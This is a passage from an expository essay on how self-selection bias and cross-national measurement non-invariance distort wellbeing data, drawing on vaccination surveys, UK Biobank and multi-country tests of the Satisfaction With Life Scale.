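People may well have stronger reasons to avoid political pollsters than mood apps. If the happy and unhappy halves of the population joined Mappiness in the ratio that Stone and colleagues found for people fairly high and fairly low on the Cantril ladder (31.5% to 29.6%), ρ would be about 0.0008, and the app's 32,000 users would be as informative as a random sample of about 1,000. That is far more than 26 and enough for many purposes, but the ratio is very uncertain.

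Meng emphasises that, for a fixed ρ, the error relative to that of a random sample grows with the size of the population. In practice, ρ would probably change with the dataset. If Mappiness had recruited ten times as many users and happy people were still one and a half times as likely to join, the correlation would rise to about 0.016 and the error would stay at 0.2 standard deviations. Recruiting more users reduces the error only if it brings in the kinds of people who were missing before.

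### Three surveys of vaccination

Researchers can rarely check a large survey against the true average, but they could during the US vaccination campaign of 2021. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys with official counts of adults who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine.

| Survey | Typical number of responses | Overestimate in May 2021 |
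|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 percentage points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | 14 percentage points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a week | 4 percentage points |

In April, the Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly responses gave an estimate of the national vaccination rate only as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than 10 people. Its margins of error were too small to see on a graph. The Axios–Ipsos survey had much wider margins, which included the official figure in 10 of its 11 waves.

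Both large surveys invited people at random, which in principle made them better designed than an app that people choose to download, but very few people responded. Andridge (2023) reports in *Using Proxy Pattern-Mixture Models to Explain Bias in Estimates* that between 6.6% and 7.8% responded to Household Pulse, and that about 0.5% to 1.5% of the Facebook users who saw an invitation on a given day accepted it. Axios–Ipsos used a standing panel that the polling company Ipsos had recruited from random postal addresses, and Ipsos gave tablets and internet access to members who had none at home.

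Similar errors occurred in other countries. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports that in India, the Facebook survey overestimated vaccination by an average of 37 points with a median of 25,000 responses, while a smaller designed survey with a median of 2,700 was off by 14. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* checked 34 German surveys and found a median error of 9.8 points. Most overestimated vaccination, but some underestimated it, by up to 10.7 points.

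Reinhart and Tibshirani, who helped design the Facebook survey, dispute part of this analysis. In *Big data, big problems* (2021), they accept that the survey overestimated vaccination but note that Meng's formula assumes people answer correctly. They raise the possibility that some unvaccinated respondents may have been embarrassed to say so, and that the Axios–Ipsos question made this easier to admit because it asked whether respondents knew anyone who had received the vaccine and let them answer that a relative had. If they are right, some of the error that Bradley and colleagues attribute to data quality came from the question's wording rather than from who took part.

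This objection matters even more for wellbeing. Meng's formula describes only the error in the average report, r. Even if ρ were zero, inferring average latent wellbeing, w, from that average could add a second error, because the average report also depends on the intercept and loading that turn w into r. There is no official count of how happy people are that could reveal either error.

### How taking part can create a relationship

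Many researchers care less about averages than about what goes together with happiness, but self-selection can distort these relationships too. Imagine 400 people, half in good health and half in poor health. In each half, 100 people are happy and 100 are unhappy, so health and happiness are unrelated. Now suppose that healthy people and happy people are both more willing to join a study.

| | People | Share who join | Participants |
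|---|---|---|---|
| Good health, happy | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| Good health, unhappy | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Poor health, happy | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Poor health, unhappy | 100 | 5% | 5 |

Among the participants, 40 of the 60 people in good health are happy (67%), compared with 20 of the 25 people in poor health (80%). An analyst who saw only these 85 people would conclude that people in poor health are happier. Nobody gave a false answer, and a study of 400 million people with the same joining rates would produce the same percentages.

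The reversal arises because unhappiness deters people in poor health more than people in good health. It halves the joining rate among healthy people, from 40% to 20%, but cuts it by three quarters among unhealthy people, from 20% to 5%. If 10% of unhappy people in poor health had joined, unhappiness would have halved the rate in both groups, and 67% of participants in each would have been happy. If 15% had joined, healthy people would have looked happier. So the direction of the error depends on how health and happiness combine to affect participation, which researchers seldom know.

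Epidemiologists call this collider bias because the effects of two variables "collide" in a third, here participation, and the analyst looks only at people who participated. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* describes the classic case, in which researchers study only hospital patients and find negative relationships between risk factors that are unrelated in the general population. In *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity*, Griffith, Morris and colleagues (2020) warned that the same could happen in COVID-19 research that relied on hospital patients, people who had been tested, or volunteers.

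There is some evidence of such a reversal in happiness data. Heffetz and Rabin (2013), in *Conclusions Regarding Cross-Group Differences in Happiness Depend on Difficulty of Reaching Respondents*, used a telephone survey that recorded how many calls it took to reach each person. Women were happier than men among people who were easy to reach, but less happy than men among those who were hard to reach. A survey that stopped calling early could therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about which sex is happier. People who seek out a happiness app are presumably even easier to reach than those who answer the first call.

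### UK Biobank

The most thorough measurements of how volunteering distorts relationships come from UK Biobank, a health database used in more than 3,200 papers. Between 2006 and 2010 it invited 9.2 million people aged 40 to 69 who lived near one of its 22 assessment centres, and 5.5% took part. *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering* (van Alten, Domingue and colleagues, 2024) compared almost half a million participants with census records for people of the same ages in the same areas. The census had a 95% response rate, so it is close to representative of everyone invited.

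Participants were healthier and better off than the census group. Only 4.4% reported poor health, compared with 9.3% of the census group, even though participants were about three and a half years older on average. Homeowners made up 89.9% of participants and 73.6% of the census group.

All 21 relationships that van Alten and colleagues tested differed between the census and UK Biobank. In the census, people in poor health were about 50 percentage points less likely to be employed, but in UK Biobank the gap was only about 30 points. Some relationships had the wrong sign in UK Biobank. People born before 1950 were about 5 points more likely than younger people to report poor health in the census, but slightly less likely to do so in UK Biobank, presumably because older people in poor health were less likely to take part.

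*Participation bias in the UK Biobank distorts genetic associations and downstream analyses* (Schoeler, Speed and colleagues, 2023) used a different benchmark, the Health Survey for England, and reached a similar conclusion. The correlation between employment status and overall health was −0.25 in that survey but only −0.06 in UK Biobank. Other correlations were too strong in UK Biobank, such as the one between household size and income, which was 0.31 there and 0.20 in the survey.

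Both teams then gave more weight to the kinds of people who had rarely volunteered, which removed most of the distortion. On average, van Alten and colleagues removed 87% of the error in relationships between yes-or-no variables, such as being employed and being in poor health, and 78% for variables with more values, such as years of education. Schoeler and colleagues removed a median of 97% of the error, with a range of 58% to almost 100% across individual relationships.

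These figures are probably too optimistic for wellbeing. Both teams tested their weights on the variables they had used to build them. A census doesn't measure happiness, so neither team could build it into the weights. Van Alten and colleagues also ran a fairer test. They left out both variables in a relationship, recalculated the weights and checked how well the new weights corrected that relationship. The weights still removed about 69% of the error. But the variables they left out, such as employment, health and home ownership, are closely tied to those that remained, such as age and number of cars, while happiness is less closely tied to any of them.

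Weighting also made the estimates less precise, because they came to depend heavily on a few people from groups that rarely volunteered. After weighting, the 491,268 participants provided about as much information as a representative sample of 157,000, or 32% of the original number. This loss of precision is acceptable for a database this large.

### Weighting and the assumption behind it

One way statisticians make a sample resemble the population is post-stratification. They divide the population into cells, such as women in their fifties with a degree, and calculate the participants' average score in each cell. They then weight each average by the cell's share of the population, which they usually know from a census. A cell that makes up 10% of the population counts for 10% of the result, however many of its members took part.

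Post-stratification becomes unreliable when there are many cells, because some will contain few participants or none. Inverse-probability weighting instead uses a statistical model to estimate each person's chance of taking part, and weights each participant by one divided by that chance. If 1 in 100 people like Anna join and 1 in 1,000 people like Ben do, Anna stands for 100 people and Ben for 1,000. Both UK Biobank teams used this method. Van Alten and colleagues started with 4,820 predictors, including combinations such as age with region, and used an algorithm to select the useful ones.

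Multilevel regression with post-stratification predicts a person's score, rather than their chance of taking part, from characteristics such as age, sex, education and region. Where few participants share a combination of characteristics, the model pulls the estimate for that group towards those of similar groups. The analyst then averages the estimates, weighting each group by its census count. In Mappiness, the estimate for pensioners would draw partly on the scores of older people still at work. That estimate would be steadier than one that gave the few retired participants huge weights, but it would be wrong if retirement changes happiness in a way that those participants' scores don't show.

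All three methods assume that, within each cell or among people with the same characteristics, taking part is unrelated to wellbeing. If, among women in their fifties with a degree, the happier ones are more likely to join, the average for that cell will be too high. Weighting the cell as a whole can't correct this, because the weight applies equally to happy and unhappy participants.

The vaccine surveys suggest how badly this assumption can fail. The Facebook survey's weights covered age, gender and state but not education, and people without a college degree remained underrepresented by nearly 20 percentage points. Better weights would have reduced its error. But Household Pulse weighted by education and race as well as age, sex and state, and still overestimated vaccination by 14 percentage points. Unless a great many people misreported their vaccination status, vaccinated people must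 have been more likely to respond than unvaccinated people of the same age, sex, race and education.

For wellbeing, the most worrying variables affect both mood and participation but appear in no census. Neuroticism is an obvious candidate, since less neurotic people seem somewhat more willing to join phone studies. Van Alten and colleagues mention personality as a possible influence that their weights leave out. The Fitbit data from All of Us are also discouraging, because weighting by age or race would have helped little.

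An analyst who doubts the assumption can at least calculate how much the estimate depends on it. Andridge does this for the two large vaccine surveys by predicting each respondent's vaccination from age, sex, education and race, and comparing the respondents' average prediction with the population's. Andridge then assumes that non-respondents differ from respondents in actual vaccination in the same direction as in predicted vaccination, by some multiple of that gap. The multiple ranges from the correlation between predicted and actual vaccination, if taking part depends only on the demographic characteristics, to one divided by that correlation, if it depends only on actual vaccination. The resulting ranges included the official vaccination rate in every wave of both surveys, whereas the surveys' own margins of error included it only twice.

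This worked because demographic characteristics predicted vaccination moderately well, with a correlation that rose from about 0.25 to slightly over 0.5 during the campaign. They predict happiness less well. Income, for instance, had a correlation of only 0.17 with life satisfaction in Killingsworth's data. Suppose an app's users have predicted scores 0.1 standard deviations above the population's. With a correlation of 0.5, non-users would be between 0.05 and 0.2 standard deviations less satisfied than users. With a correlation of 0.17, the range would be 0.02 to 0.6, which is too wide to be very useful, though more characteristics would narrow it somewhat. The method would also make no adjustment if users matched the population perfectly on demographics, even if every one of them had joined because they were happy.

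### Comparing people with themselves

Researchers who work with app data can address much of this problem by comparing people with themselves, as MacKerron and Mourato did when they compared the same people's scores in green places and in towns. If someone is always cheerful, their cheerfulness raises both scores equally, so subtracting one from the other removes it, however strongly cheerfulness affects who installs the app. Some epidemiologists go further and argue that carefully designed studies of cause and effect don't need representative participants at all.

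Subtraction removes stable differences in how happy people are, but not differences in how much a given change affects them. Suppose that being in a park adds 10 points to happiness for half the population and 2 points for the other half, so the average gain is 6. If the people who gain 10 points are twice as likely to install the app, the average gain among users will be 7.3, even if every comparison within a person is correct. Meng's formula also applies here, with each person's gain in place of their score. Van Alten and colleagues distinguish this problem from collider bias because the result is true of the participants and is wrong only when researchers extend it to other people. Randomly assigning participants to visit parks would not solve the problem, since the experiment would still measure the effect only on those who joined.

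How much self-selection matters depends on how much effects vary between people. If nearly everyone enjoys parks about equally, even a very unusual sample will give a roughly correct estimate. But hardly any Mappiness participants were retired, and a park may do more for a lonely pensioner than for a young professional, or less for someone who struggles to walk there. Weighting can correct for such differences if researchers know which characteristics matter and have enough participants who have them.

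The same issue arises when researchers track a whole population over time. Reinhart and Tibshirani defend the Facebook survey by arguing that it was meant to follow trends and that a steady bias does not prevent this. They illustrate the effect of selection with a simple model of two equally large groups. Members of one group are half as likely to be vaccinated as members of the other and, in one version, a quarter as likely to answer the survey. These ratios never change. In this model, the survey estimate is 18% when the true vaccination rate is 15%, and 72% when the true rate is 60%. The estimate therefore rises by 54 points while the true rate rises by 45, although nobody has become more or less willing to respond.

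The real survey's results were much like this. Its error grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May, so it exaggerated the increase. Yet it correctly showed vaccination rising in every state, and by May its ranking of the states agreed well with the official one. Similarly, data from volunteers may be good enough to show, for example, that people feel better at weekends, but not to measure how much better the average person feels.

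Within-person comparisons also require people to answer equally readily in the situations being compared. If users ignore the phone when they are stressed in town but answer it when they are stressed in a park, they will look happier in town than they are. Mood then affects which moments enter the data, and subtracting each person's average does not remove that error. These comparisons also cannot show who is worst off, because the subtraction removes differences in average happiness between people.

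## Testing whether a life-satisfaction scale works alike across nations

Even if every adult in two countries answered the same questionnaire, which would remove self-selection, a gap between the countries' average scores could still come from the questionnaire. The intercept a and loading b, which turn latent wellbeing into a score, may differ between the countries. Researchers can't detect this with a single question, because a higher intercept raises a country's average just as higher wellbeing does. With several questions about the same thing, they can partly check for it by seeing whether the answers fit together in the same way in both countries. In *Life satisfaction around the world* (2025), Swami, Stieger and colleagues describe the five-item Satisfaction With Life Scale as by far the most widely used measure of life satisfaction, and researchers have now tested it in dozens of nations.

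### The factor model and its levels

The test applies the straight line from latent wellbeing to score separately to each item and each country:

item score = a(item, country) + b(item, country) × w + residual

The residual is the noise in the earlier formula, and here it includes anything that affects only one item, such as a regret that bears on a single statement. Nobody observes w, but it affects how the answers correlate. If one underlying satisfaction drives all five answers, people who agree strongly with one statement will tend to agree with the others, and the items with the largest loadings will correlate most strongly with the rest.

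For each country, 15 numbers describe how the answers vary: the variances of the five items and the covariances of the ten pairs. The model has to reproduce them with 11 parameters. Five are loadings, five are residual variances, and one is an extra link between the last two items, which both concern the past. That leaves four spare numbers per country, called degrees of freedom, for checking whether the model fits.

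Researchers then require more and more equality between countries, and each step permits a further kind of comparison.

| Level of invariance | What is the same in every country | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | A single factor lies behind the same five items | The structure of the scale |
| Metric | The loadings as well | Relationships, such as how strongly satisfaction rises with income |
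| Scalar | The loadings and the intercepts | Average life satisfaction |
| Partial scalar | The loadings and intercepts of some items, usually at least two | Averages, as estimated through those items |

Configural invariance fails when people in one country take an item to be about something else entirely. *Assessing measurement invariance of familism and parental respect across race/ethnicity in adolescents* gives the example of "fussy", which means picky in British English and easily upset in American English, so an item about fussy children would not belong to the same factor in both countries.

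Metric invariance gives w the same unit everywhere. Suppose a certain rise in income adds 0.4 to w in two countries, but the loadings are 1 in the first and 0.5 in the second. Scores then rise by 0.4 and 0.2, and an analyst would wrongly conclude that money matters half as much in the second country. Unequal intercepts do not cause this error, because adding a constant to every score in a country leaves the differences between those scores unchanged. The simulations in *The consequences of ignoring measurement invariance for path coefficients* (Guenole and Brown, 2014) show roughly this pattern. Ignoring differences in thresholds, the equivalent of intercepts for answers in ordered categories, put estimates of relationships off by less than 10%. Ignoring differences in three loadings routinely produced errors too large to accept.

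Comparing averages requires equal intercepts as well. Suppose two countries have the same average wellbeing, w = 0, and loadings of 1 on every item. In the first country, all five intercepts are 4.4. In the second, the translators of "The conditions of my life are excellent" chose a milder word for "excellent", so people agree more readily and the intercept for that item is 5.0 instead of 4.4. The second country scores 0.6 higher on the item and 0.12 higher on the average of all five, although its people are no better off. Testing the scalar model can detect this, because the model lets the countries' item averages differ only through average wellbeing, and a difference in wellbeing would shift all five items equally.

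Now suppose that people in the second country are readier to agree with statements about themselves, so that all five intercepts are 5.0. The country's average total rises from 22 to 25, above the band that counts as average, and a welfare target fitted to these scores would record a false gap of 0.6 points per item. In the Dutch sample that Joshanloo (2022) analysed in *Do Cross-Group Differences in Life Satisfaction Reflect Measurement Bias or True Differences*, the standard deviation of scores was about 1.14, so the false gap is more than half a standard deviation. But this time the scalar model fits perfectly, with the second country's average wellbeing estimated at 0.6 instead of 0. The same happens whenever intercepts shift in proportion to the loadings. The test can detect an item that behaves differently from the others, but not a habit of answering that affects all of them alike.

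### How researchers judge the fit

Researchers fit the configural, metric and scalar models in turn and look at how much worse the fit becomes. With tens of thousands of participants, even trivial differences are statistically significant, so researchers rely mainly on fit indices. The comparative fit index (CFI) is the share of misfit that a model removes, compared with a baseline model in which the items are unrelated. A CFI of .961 means that 3.9% of the baseline misfit remains, and values near .95 or higher count as good. The root-mean-square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit per degree of freedom. Zero is perfect and values near .06 are good, though the index tends to be high when there are many groups.

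The cut-offs for a change in fit vary with the number of groups. Joshanloo, who compared two to four groups at a time, allowed the CFI to fall by .010 and the RMSEA to rise by .015 at each step. Swami and colleagues, who had many more groups, loosened these limits to about .020 and .030 for the metric model but kept .010 and .015 for the scalar model. These limits are rules of thumb. A CFI fall of .010 does not correspond to a set number of points on the satisfaction scale, and it could come from one badly translated item in a large sample or from slight differences everywhere.

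With dozens of countries, some item nearly always differs somewhere, and the alignment method helps researchers find out which. It begins with the configural model, in which every country has its own loadings and intercepts, and then searches for the country averages of w that minimise the overall differences in loadings and intercepts. It favours solutions with a few large differences and many negligible ones. In the first invented example, it would attribute the gap to the item about excellent conditions, because the alternative is that the four other items all differ slightly. The method can go wrong if most items in a country differ, since it then treats those items as the norm. Swami and colleagues expect its estimates of averages to become less valid when more than about 20% of the loadings and intercepts differ. *Strong-ties and weak-ties rationalities*, a study of four societies,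 uses a limit of 25% and meets it partly by dropping items that worked differently in two or more societies, but a scale with only five items would soon have too few left to compare.

### The test in 65 nations

Swami and colleagues used data from a project on body image and nature in which 253 scientists recruited 56,968 adults in 65 nations between November 2020 and February 2022. Participants answered in 40 languages. The researchers treated speakers of different languages in the same nation as separate groups, which gave 72 national groups. The table shows the CFI for each model.

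| Groups compared | Configural | Metric | Scalar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 national groups | .983 | .961 | .853 |
| 40 languages | .987 | .972 | .885 |
| 3 gender identities | .996 | .994 | .991 |
| 3 age groups | .994 | .993 | .985 |

A single factor fitted well everywhere. Metric invariance roughly held across nations. The CFI fell by .022, just over the limit of .020, but the RMSEA rose by only .005, and the researchers accepted this as close enough. By the stricter limit of .010 that Joshanloo used, the scale would have failed at this step across both nations and languages. The scale still seems good enough for comparing, for example, how strongly satisfaction is related to marriage in different countries, though small differences between countries could come from differences in the loadings.

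Scalar invariance across nations failed. The CFI fell by .108, more than ten times the permitted amount, and the RMSEA rose by .050, more than three times its limit. With changes this large, the choice of cut-off hardly matters. If the 72 groups differed only in how satisfied people were, the misfit would have stayed near 4%, but it rose to almost 15%.

The scale did much better across gender and age, where scalar invariance held. Women and men had almost identical average satisfaction, and people aged 45 and over were 0.13 standard deviations more satisfied than those under 25. But these comparisons pool all the nations, which can hide differences that run in opposite directions in different places. *Measurement Invariance and Construct Validity of the Satisfaction With Life Scale (SWLS)* reviews a study of adolescents in 24 countries and regions where this happened. The scale worked alike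 for girls and boys in the pooled sample, but full scalar invariance held in only 10 of the 24 places when each was analyzed separately.

In the alignment analysis, each item's loading was invariant in 55 to 69 of the 72 national groups, but its intercept was invariant in only 38 to 47. All five items had invariant loadings and intercepts in just seven groups: English speakers in Canada, the Philippines and the United Arab Emirates, and participants in Cyprus, Lithuania, Serbia and Slovenia. The item counts that Swami and colleagues give imply that between 23% and 31% of all loadings and intercepts differed, above the 20% at which they expect alignment's averages to lose validity. They used alignment mainly as a guide for building another model.

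They single out "The conditions of my life are excellent" as the least invariant item, and suggest that "excellent" connotes different things in different places, or that people in some nations think one can be satisfied without excellent conditions. Language seems to matter within nations too. In all six nations where participants answered in more than one language, scalar invariance failed between the languages, although it nearly held in Canada, China and India. Some of these language groups also differed in gender or age. In the Philippines, everyone who answered in English was a man, while 73% of those who answered in Tagalog were women. In Iceland, people who answered in Icelandic were on average 16 years older than those who answered in English. But since the scale worked alike across gender and age in the pooled data, these differences probably explain only part of the failure.

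### Comparing averages through two items

Swami and colleagues had to rely on partial scalar invariance to compare nations. They first dropped Iraq and Nigeria, which contributed far more than their share of the misfit, and Arabic speakers in the United Arab Emirates, whose answers were too inconsistent to form a reliable scale. Only three of the nations were in sub-Saharan Africa, and Nigeria had supplied 63% of the participants from those three. Dropping the groups in which a scale works worst makes sense when the aim is a model that fits, but it leaves no comparable estimate for those people, which is a serious loss for a welfare target meant to represent everyone.

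For the 69 remaining groups, the researchers chose two anchor items, "In most ways my life is close to my ideal" and "I am satisfied with my life". They assumed that these two had the same loadings and intercepts in every group and let those of the other three items vary. The country averages therefore depend on that assumption.

The evidence for partial scalar invariance is not very good. The partial model had a CFI of .959, compared with .973 for the metric model in the same 69 groups. This drop of .014 exceeds the limit of .010 that Swami and colleagues set for scalar models, and the RMSEA rose by .029, almost twice their limit of .015. They write that the partial model compares "reasonably well" with the metric model, but it would meet only the looser limits they set for metric invariance.

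Even this comparison makes the partial model look better than it is. The metric model holds all five loadings equal across groups, while the partial model lets three of them vary and adds equal intercepts for the two anchors. The partial model has fewer restrictions, with 412 degrees of freedom against 548, but it fits worse. Since freeing loadings can't worsen the fit, the additional misfit must come from holding the anchors' intercepts equal.

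The alignment results are consistent with this. The intercept for "In most ways my life is close to my ideal" was invariant in 38 of the 72 groups, the fewest of any item. Swami and colleagues chose it as an anchor because it was one of the two most stable items overall once they also considered its loading and a second index of invariance. But alignment had flagged its intercept as different in at least 31 of the 69 groups in the final comparison. With only two anchors, the only test of equal intercepts in each country is whether the gap between its average scores on the two items matches the model's prediction. If both anchors' intercepts are too high in some country, the model will overestimate how satisfied its people are.

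The averages from this model varied widely. Participants in French-speaking Canada, Israel, and Bosnia and Herzegovina were between 1.25 and 1.44 standard deviations more satisfied than those in the United Kingdom. The three lowest groups, Taiwan, Japan and Ukraine, were between 0.05 and 0.19 standard deviations below the UK. British participants were therefore near the bottom, and participants in Lebanon, Palestine and Bangladesh were about as satisfied as the British participants or more so. That may be true of the people who answered during the pandemic, but it would be unwise to conclude that it is true of the four populations.

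Alignment ranked the groups in much the same order, with an agreement of .92, where 1 is perfect. This gives some reassurance that the ranking does not depend on the choice of anchors. But the agreement doesn't independently confirm the ranking, because both methods use the same people's answers and neither can detect a national habit of answering high or low on everything.

Swami and colleagues recommend against using observed scores to compare the means of nations or languages, and advise researchers who do compare nations to use models with partial or approximate invariance. The press release in Scimex's *Life satisfaction measures provide information across genders, nations, ages, and languages* (2025) was more upbeat, stating that the scale "generally holds up well when applied across diverse groups of people". This fairly describes the results for gender, age and the single factor,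 and the release adds that invariance across nations was imperfect and that researchers should be careful. Still, a developer who read only the release could easily conclude that national averages are ready to use.

### Who took the test

These participants were also volunteers. In all but nine places, researchers collected the data online. They recruited whoever they could reach and kept no record of how many people declined. Only 15.5% of participants lived in rural areas. More than half had completed tertiary education, and 2.5% had no more than primary schooling. The 267 participants in Pakistan were 21 years old on average, and all lived in towns or cities. The 292 in Indonesia were 20 on average.

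Self-selection clearly affects the ranking. The Japanese group consisted of 360 women with an average age of 49, and the French-speaking Canadian group was 88% female and unusually well educated, so the gap in their scores is between two particular sets of volunteers. The effect on the invariance test is harder to predict. Educated city-dwellers who answer online surveys may be more alike across nations than other people in those nations are, so a sample that included farmers and people with little schooling might have shown larger differences in loadings and intercepts. But if the recruits were mostly students in one country and mostly middle-aged professionals in another, some of the differences between nations may be differences between students and professionals.

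Because of administrative oversights, 17 of the 72 groups rated the items from 1 to 5 instead of 1 to 7. The researchers converted these answers to the longer scale, so that a 5 became 6.8. In a supplementary analysis, scalar invariance held between groups that used the two scales, which suggests that the mistake had little effect.

### Other nations and another questionnaire

Earlier studies with other kinds of participants reached similar results. *Measurement Invariance of SWLS Across 26 Countries* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2017) used three methods, including alignment, to test the scale on company managers. All three methods supported configural and metric invariance but not scalar invariance. The researchers obtained partial scalar invariance by letting the intercepts of three items differ between countries, which left the same two items as anchors that Swami and colleagues later used.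 The managers were mostly men, and each national sample had between 157 and 500 people.

Teenagers' answers were harder to compare. Jovanović, Rudnev and colleagues (2022), in *The Satisfaction with Life Scale in Adolescent Samples*, studied 22,710 people aged 13 to 19 in 24 countries and regions. The single-factor model fitted well in only 19 of them. With separate modifications for the other five, partial metric invariance held across all 24, but partial scalar invariance held in only a subset of nine. The data came from surveys over a decade that recruited participants in different ways, which may explain some of these results. Still, a scale that has one factor among adults may not have one among younger people, who make up a large part of most app audiences.

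Smaller studies have also mostly failed to find scalar invariance. Swami and colleagues cite a review by Emerson, Guhn and Gadermann of research published between 1985 and 2016, in which 10 of the 11 studies that compared nations supported only configural or metric invariance. Each of the scale's five items was non-invariant in at least some of the research, so no single item is the obvious one to remove. A few comparisons of two to five nations have supported full or partial scalar invariance, mainly in South America and Western Europe and typically among university students. A scale may pass more easily when the countries share a language or the participants lead similar lives.

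By contrast, a study within one country found that the scale worked alike across all the groups it compared. Joshanloo tested the Dutch version on 5,369 members of a panel drawn at random from the population register. Full scalar invariance held across gender, four age groups and three levels of education. It also held between people who found the survey difficult and those who did not, and between people of Dutch background and first- or second-generation immigrants. People of Dutch background scored 5.10 on average and people of foreign background 4.80, and differences in particular items do not seem to explain the gap.

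This result suggests that language and living in the same society matter more than where someone's family comes from. But the evidence is limited, because the study grouped all 987 people of foreign background together. If Turkish and German immigrants read an item in opposite ways, the differences might cancel out. Immigrants who answer long questionnaires in Dutch every month are also probably better integrated than most. Still, within a single country at least, a developer has decent grounds for treating a gap in scores as a gap in satisfaction.

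Researchers have found similar problems with a broader measure, the Secure Flourishing Index, which has 12 items in six domains, including health, relationships and finances as well as happiness. *Evaluating measurement (non)-invariance of the Secure Flourishing Index* reports an analysis of 124,993 people in 23 countries. The analysis lets every item's parameters vary with country, age and gender, rather than accepting or rejecting equality for all countries at once. It treats each difference as zero unless there is clear evidence otherwise. The six-domain structure was largely the same across groups, but country affected at least one parameter of every item. Age affected the intercepts of five items.

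Every item varied with country, but a single difference from the reference country was enough for an item to count as varying. With 23 countries, each item had more than 20 chances to differ on each kind of parameter. For comparing averages, the size of the differences matters more than their existence. The correlations between the domains also varied between countries, which is more troubling. Two domains that rise and fall together in one country may be fairly separate in another, so a single total would summarise people's lives better in the first country than in the second.

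### Whether comparisons need invariance

*Clusters of cultures*, a study of family values in Europe, describes a disagreement over whether researchers must establish scalar invariance before they compare nations. Some of the best-known research on cultural differences, by Geert Hofstede, Ronald Inglehart and Shalom Schwartz, infers a culture's values from the average scores of comparable samples. Specialists in factor models, such as Eldad Davidov and colleagues, reply that such comparisons are valid only if scalar invariance holds. Schwartz partly agrees, because he thinks researchers shouldn't compare values whose meanings differ across cultures.

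Hofstede surveyed employees of IBM, which had recruited and trained them in the same way in every country, and argued that any differences between them must reflect culture. Matching participants like this helps control who is in the data but does little about the questionnaire, because two IBM engineers with the same education may still understand "excellent" differently in Japanese and in Spanish. The study by Jang and colleagues comes close to testing Hofstede's argument, since scalar invariance failed even though all its participants were managers.

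A better argument for comparing averages is that full scalar invariance is too strict a requirement. Swami and colleagues accept that it is often unrealistic with many groups. A model can fail the test because of differences that hardly affect the averages, as in the example where an intercept that was 0.6 too high on one item raised the average of all five by only 0.12. If some items are too high in a country and others too low, the errors will partly cancel. On this view, researchers should ask how large the resulting error is compared with the gap that interests them. A gap of 1.4 standard deviations, like the one between French-speaking Canada and the UK, could survive a good deal of error. Many neighbours in a ranking of 69 groups must be less than 0.1 apart, which is too close to survive the same error.

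This argument seems partly right, but the errors cancel only if they are unrelated. A national habit of agreeing with statements, or of avoiding the ends of the scale, shifts answers to all five items in the same direction, so averaging over more items does not reduce that error.

Another objection is that the factor model misdescribes what a satisfaction score is. The model treats the five answers as effects of a single underlying satisfaction, so it attributes a country's unusually high score on "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing" to a faulty intercept for that item. But people there may have fewer regrets. If freedom from regret is part of a good life, the model discards information about their welfare that a developer would want. The test can't settle which description is correct, because a real difference in regret and a difference in how people understand the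 item produce the same numbers. Anyone who makes this objection has to defend the five statements as an account of what makes a life go well, justify weighting them equally, and rule out a bad translation by asking people what they took the item to mean.

Finally, defenders of national averages can point out that the averages correlate with other measures as expected. Gallup's findings on hunger and pain support large differences in the Cantril ladder in this way. The similar evidence from the 65 nations is weaker than it looks. In the analysis by Swami and colleagues, groups with higher average financial security were more satisfied, and security accounted for about 10% of the variation between groups. But the question asked people how secure they felt compared with others of their own age in their own country, where 2 meant "same". If the samples were representative and people judged their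 position accurately, the average should be close to 2 in rich and poor countries alike. It ranged from 1.49 in Iraq to 2.48 in Taiwan. Much of that variation must come from who took part or from how people in different countries answer such questions, and either could also raise satisfaction scores. These errors may therefore partly explain the correlation, so it is weak evidence against them.

A factor model cannot detect a habit that shifts every answer, which is a problem for both sides of the dispute. A scale that passes the test may therefore still give wrong averages, although one that fails may give usable averages when the gaps between countries are large. To distinguish a satisfied population from one that readily agrees, researchers need information from outside the questionnaire, such as how people in both countries rate the same description of someone else's life.

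## What people have in mind when they rate their lives

Most global comparisons of wellbeing rest on a single question about life as a whole, so researchers cannot apply the factor test, which needs several items. Suppose one country averages 7 out of 10 on such a question and another averages 5. People in the first country may be better off. The two populations may instead be equally well off but understand the question differently. Or people in the second country may report their satisfaction accurately but care more about something the question omits, such as how their family is doing. The scores alone do not show which explanation is right. A developer building a welfare target should learn from the gap if people differ in wellbeing, correct it if they understand the question differently, and add another measure if the question omits what they value.

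### The ladder and the satisfaction question

The World Happiness Report, an annual ranking of countries, uses Gallup's data on the Cantril ladder. Most statistical agencies instead ask people how satisfied they are with their lives. *Are international happiness rankings reliable?* (2025) compares the two questions across three surveys. The Gallup World Poll always includes the ladder but asked about satisfaction only between 2007 and 2010, and only in some countries. The World Values Survey asks about satisfaction. The Global Flourishing Study put both questions to about 200,000 people in 22 countries in 2023.

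The table shows how well the resulting rankings of countries agree. A correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The last column gives the share of countries whose position differs by more than a quarter of the ranking.

| Rankings compared | Countries | Correlation | Far apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup ladder and Gallup satisfaction | 22 | 0.94 | 0% |
| Flourishing ladder and Flourishing satisfaction | 22 | 0.59 | 27% |
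| Gallup ladder and Flourishing ladder | 21 | 0.80 | 14% |
| Gallup satisfaction and Flourishing satisfaction | 17 | 0.23 | 59% |
| World Values satisfaction and Flourishing satisfaction | 21 | 0.56 | 24% |
| World Values satisfaction and Flourishing ladder | 21 | 0.75 | 19% |
| World Values satisfaction and Gallup satisfaction | 74 | 0.69 | 28% |
| World Values satisfaction and Gallup ladder | 76 | 0.66 | 37% |

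If the ladder and the satisfaction question measured two different things, each should still rank countries similarly from one survey to the next. The ladder does so fairly well, but the satisfaction question does not. The World Values Survey's satisfaction ranking is closer to the Flourishing Study's ladder ranking than to that study's satisfaction ranking. The very low figure of 0.23 compares surveys more than a decade apart, so some countries may really have changed places. But Gallup's ladder averages have been stable over the years, so real change probably doesn't explain most of the disagreement.

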